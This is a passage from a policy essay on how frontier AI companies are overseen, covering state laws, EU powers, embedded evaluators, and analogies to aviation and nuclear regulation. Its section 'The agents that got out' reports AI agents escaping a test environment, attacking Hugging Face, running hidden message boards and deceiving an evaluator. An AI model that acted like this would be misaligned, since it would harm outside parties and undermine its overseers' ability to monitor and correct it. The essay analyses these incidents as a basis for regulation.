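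Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, lets the company forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and gives state officials only a redacted report. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass an honest audit every year.

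The EU's powers are much stronger. The AI Office can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also interview a company's staff (Fortune, 2026). The AI Office's weakness is expertise. Fortune reported that it was adding 38 people, while Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

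Legal powers may improve access even when nobody uses them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could beat humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It then declined a meeting with European politicians and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the AI Office would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By September the cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The timing suggests that the AI Office's powers helped, but OpenAI had offered access to one of its models before anyone could compel it to.

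The fines are a weaker threat. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum, about every ten minutes. The EU's 3 per cent is about eleven days' revenue, so a company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model could profit from releasing it and paying the fine. It would be less willing to risk losing the European market.

The state laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Jared Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. From 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, but a better threshold might not work for long. Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models increasingly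 gain abilities in ways unrelated to training. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working. Outsiders can also combine a finished model with tools its developer never tried. An inspector who examined each model once, just before release, would miss these gains.

The chief executive still makes the main decisions under all of these laws. He decides whether to train a more capable model, how much risk to accept, how widely to use the model inside the company and when to release it. The EU can remove a model from its own market but can't stop the company from selling it elsewhere. The chief executive's staff decide, at least at first, whether something odd in the logs is an incident.

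### The agents that got out

OpenAI's staff had to make that judgement about the unauthorised traffic they saw in May 2026, which they didn't understand until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, in between, OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board the agents had set up on it. The agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

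Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that intruders had attacked it that month, and five days later OpenAI admitted that the intruders were its own agents. Early accounts mentioned one or two agents, but outside investigators later found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to get past a hacking test (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

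Anthropic learned of the break-ins by its own models only at the end of July, when it searched its old transcripts. The models had reached the internet from a test environment that another organisation provided.

The EU responded quickly at first. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. PYMNTS noted that the Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI but did not confirm when OpenAI had sent it. Reuters had by then revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it to communicate.

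In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that formal cases could open that month, though the decision might slip into January. Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

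More than four months after the attack, the regulator with the strongest powers had not opened a formal case. Its powers began only after the break-ins, which partly excuses the delay. It may also lack authority over the break-ins, because some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the EU can act against a dangerous model that is on sale but not against one that escapes during testing.

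California's law has a similar gap. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, but they did so during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report anything.

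### What an inspector could have changed

An inspector reading OpenAI's logs in May might have misunderstood the traffic just as the engineers did, though its importance is easy to see now. The better argument for an inspector is that somebody then restarted the evaluations before OpenAI could be sure the agents wouldn't rebuild their message board. A rule that tests stop until an independent person accepts the explanation wouldn't require the inspector to be cleverer than the engineers.

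Such a rule would delay testing, some of which makes models safer. If a company found 100 pieces of unexplained traffic a year and each paused a test programme for two days, the programme would be idle for more than half the year. An inspector would therefore have to decide which anomalies matter, and would sometimes get this wrong.

An inspector who worked with both companies and knew about OpenAI's traffic in June could also have asked Anthropic to search its transcripts then, weeks before OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. This wouldn't have required a very good inspector. A chief executive, however honest, couldn't have done it, because companies don't show each other their logs.

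Investigations after an accident would change too. OpenAI let three outsiders study the attack, two from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

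That was a real concession by OpenAI, and it corrected the public account of how many agents took part. But as Greenblatt (2026) mentions, OpenAI also chose which dates counted as part of the incident. It chose 7 to 13 July, although the traffic had begun in May. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong complained about the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. That agency investigates American air crashes, chooses its own questions, can compel evidence and publishes without the airline's permission. It can't ground an aircraft, so it has less power to abuse. On the day the two reports on the attack came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

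### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, both companies have given outside evaluators longer access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

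None of these outside bodies can stop a release. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but those examiners represent an agency that can restrict the bank's business, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

Even examiners with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. An evaluator needs access, and somebody needs the authority to act on the findings, but having both doesn't guarantee that anyone will act in time.

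METR faced its first big test of independence on 20 October, when it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

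METR agreed with Anthropic, but the more important finding is that good safeguards would keep working on the next model, whereas limited capability stops protecting people once models improve.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying on the published documents would have trusted the company too much, even if every sentence in them was true. The review is some evidence against the suspicion that METR is too close to Anthropic, though it criticised a report and didn't stop a product launch.

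Money is still a problem. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, points out for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff with better pay. He wants the companies to fund evaluators through an independent grantmaker. He also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, a private body with legal authority to certify evaluators and enforce standards. This would help with independence and expertise, but much would depend on whether the companies chose who ran it.

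### Boeing and the nuclear plants

Aviation, which Altman offered as a model for AI, shows how a regulator can come to rely on the company it oversees to do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to check everything. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Faulty signals triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

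The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes what this arrangement missed. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

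The FAA could have refused to certify Boeing's aircraft, but it lacked information from people who didn't depend on the company. METR is in almost the opposite position at Anthropic. It employs its own six people and can publish what worries them, but it has no power to withhold certification. A law may not solve the problem either, because a small agency that regulates AI will be tempted to let the companies' experts do its work, as the FAA was.

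The FAA's authority still mattered after the crashes. Boeing's chief executive had wanted the 737 MAX to keep flying, but the FAA grounded it three days after the second crash, later than China and several other countries did, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

American nuclear power is a more hopeful example for defenders of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies running nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's, and few wanted to come last in front of their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this worked partly because another accident anywhere could have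 ruined the whole industry.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose managers had changed little despite years of criticism from the institute. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning letter about the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Rees thought the peer inspections depended on having a regulator behind them. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry over those years, but the regulator also tightened its own rules, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

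AI companies have one of the conditions that helped the nuclear industry, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict laws for all. The nuclear industry also benefited because most electricity companies sold power in separate territories and lost little by showing each other their mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, compete for the same customers, so neither would want the other's engineers reading its logs. Independent evaluators can avoid this problem, but they would need the backing of a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in case a company ignores their advice.

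### When the state is the danger

Giving a government the power to shut down an AI company's work is reasonable only if the government can be trusted with that power. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a reason for doubt. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

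Neither side gave way. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic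 asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's best argument is that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, Congress and the courts set the limits, and nobody elected Amodei to decide how the country defends itself. The Pentagon is making the same objection here as critics of the trusted leader. A supplier that keeps a veto might also use it in the middle of a war.

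Amodei replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A company can also normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong. The government could have bought from someone else, as it did, without labeling Anthropic a security risk.

This is probably the best example in the industry's history for people who trust company leaders. A chief executive accepted a serious loss to prevent what he saw as an abuse of state power, and no regulator would have done it for him. The three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. But Amodei's refusal bound only Anthropic, so the limits on surveillance depended on which supplier the Pentagon used and what terms that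 supplier accepted. When the government retaliated, Anthropic turned to the courts, an outside check on both the company and the government.

The Pentagon acted as an angry customer rather than a safety regulator, so safety agencies wouldn't necessarily all behave this way, but the dispute shows what an administration might do with one. If Anthropic had needed a federal licence to release its next model, a president who wanted to punish the company could have told the agency to find a problem with the model. The agency could easily have claimed to find a danger if the evidence was secret and few people could judge it.

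Legislators can reduce this risk by keeping emergency stops short, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, writing narrow grounds for a halt into the law, and protecting the agency's head from dismissal for political reasons. They could also leave some powers with the states and the EU, so that no single government controls every check. An agency with only those powers would have had much less to threaten Anthropic with, but a reckless company with good lawyers could also wait it out more easily.
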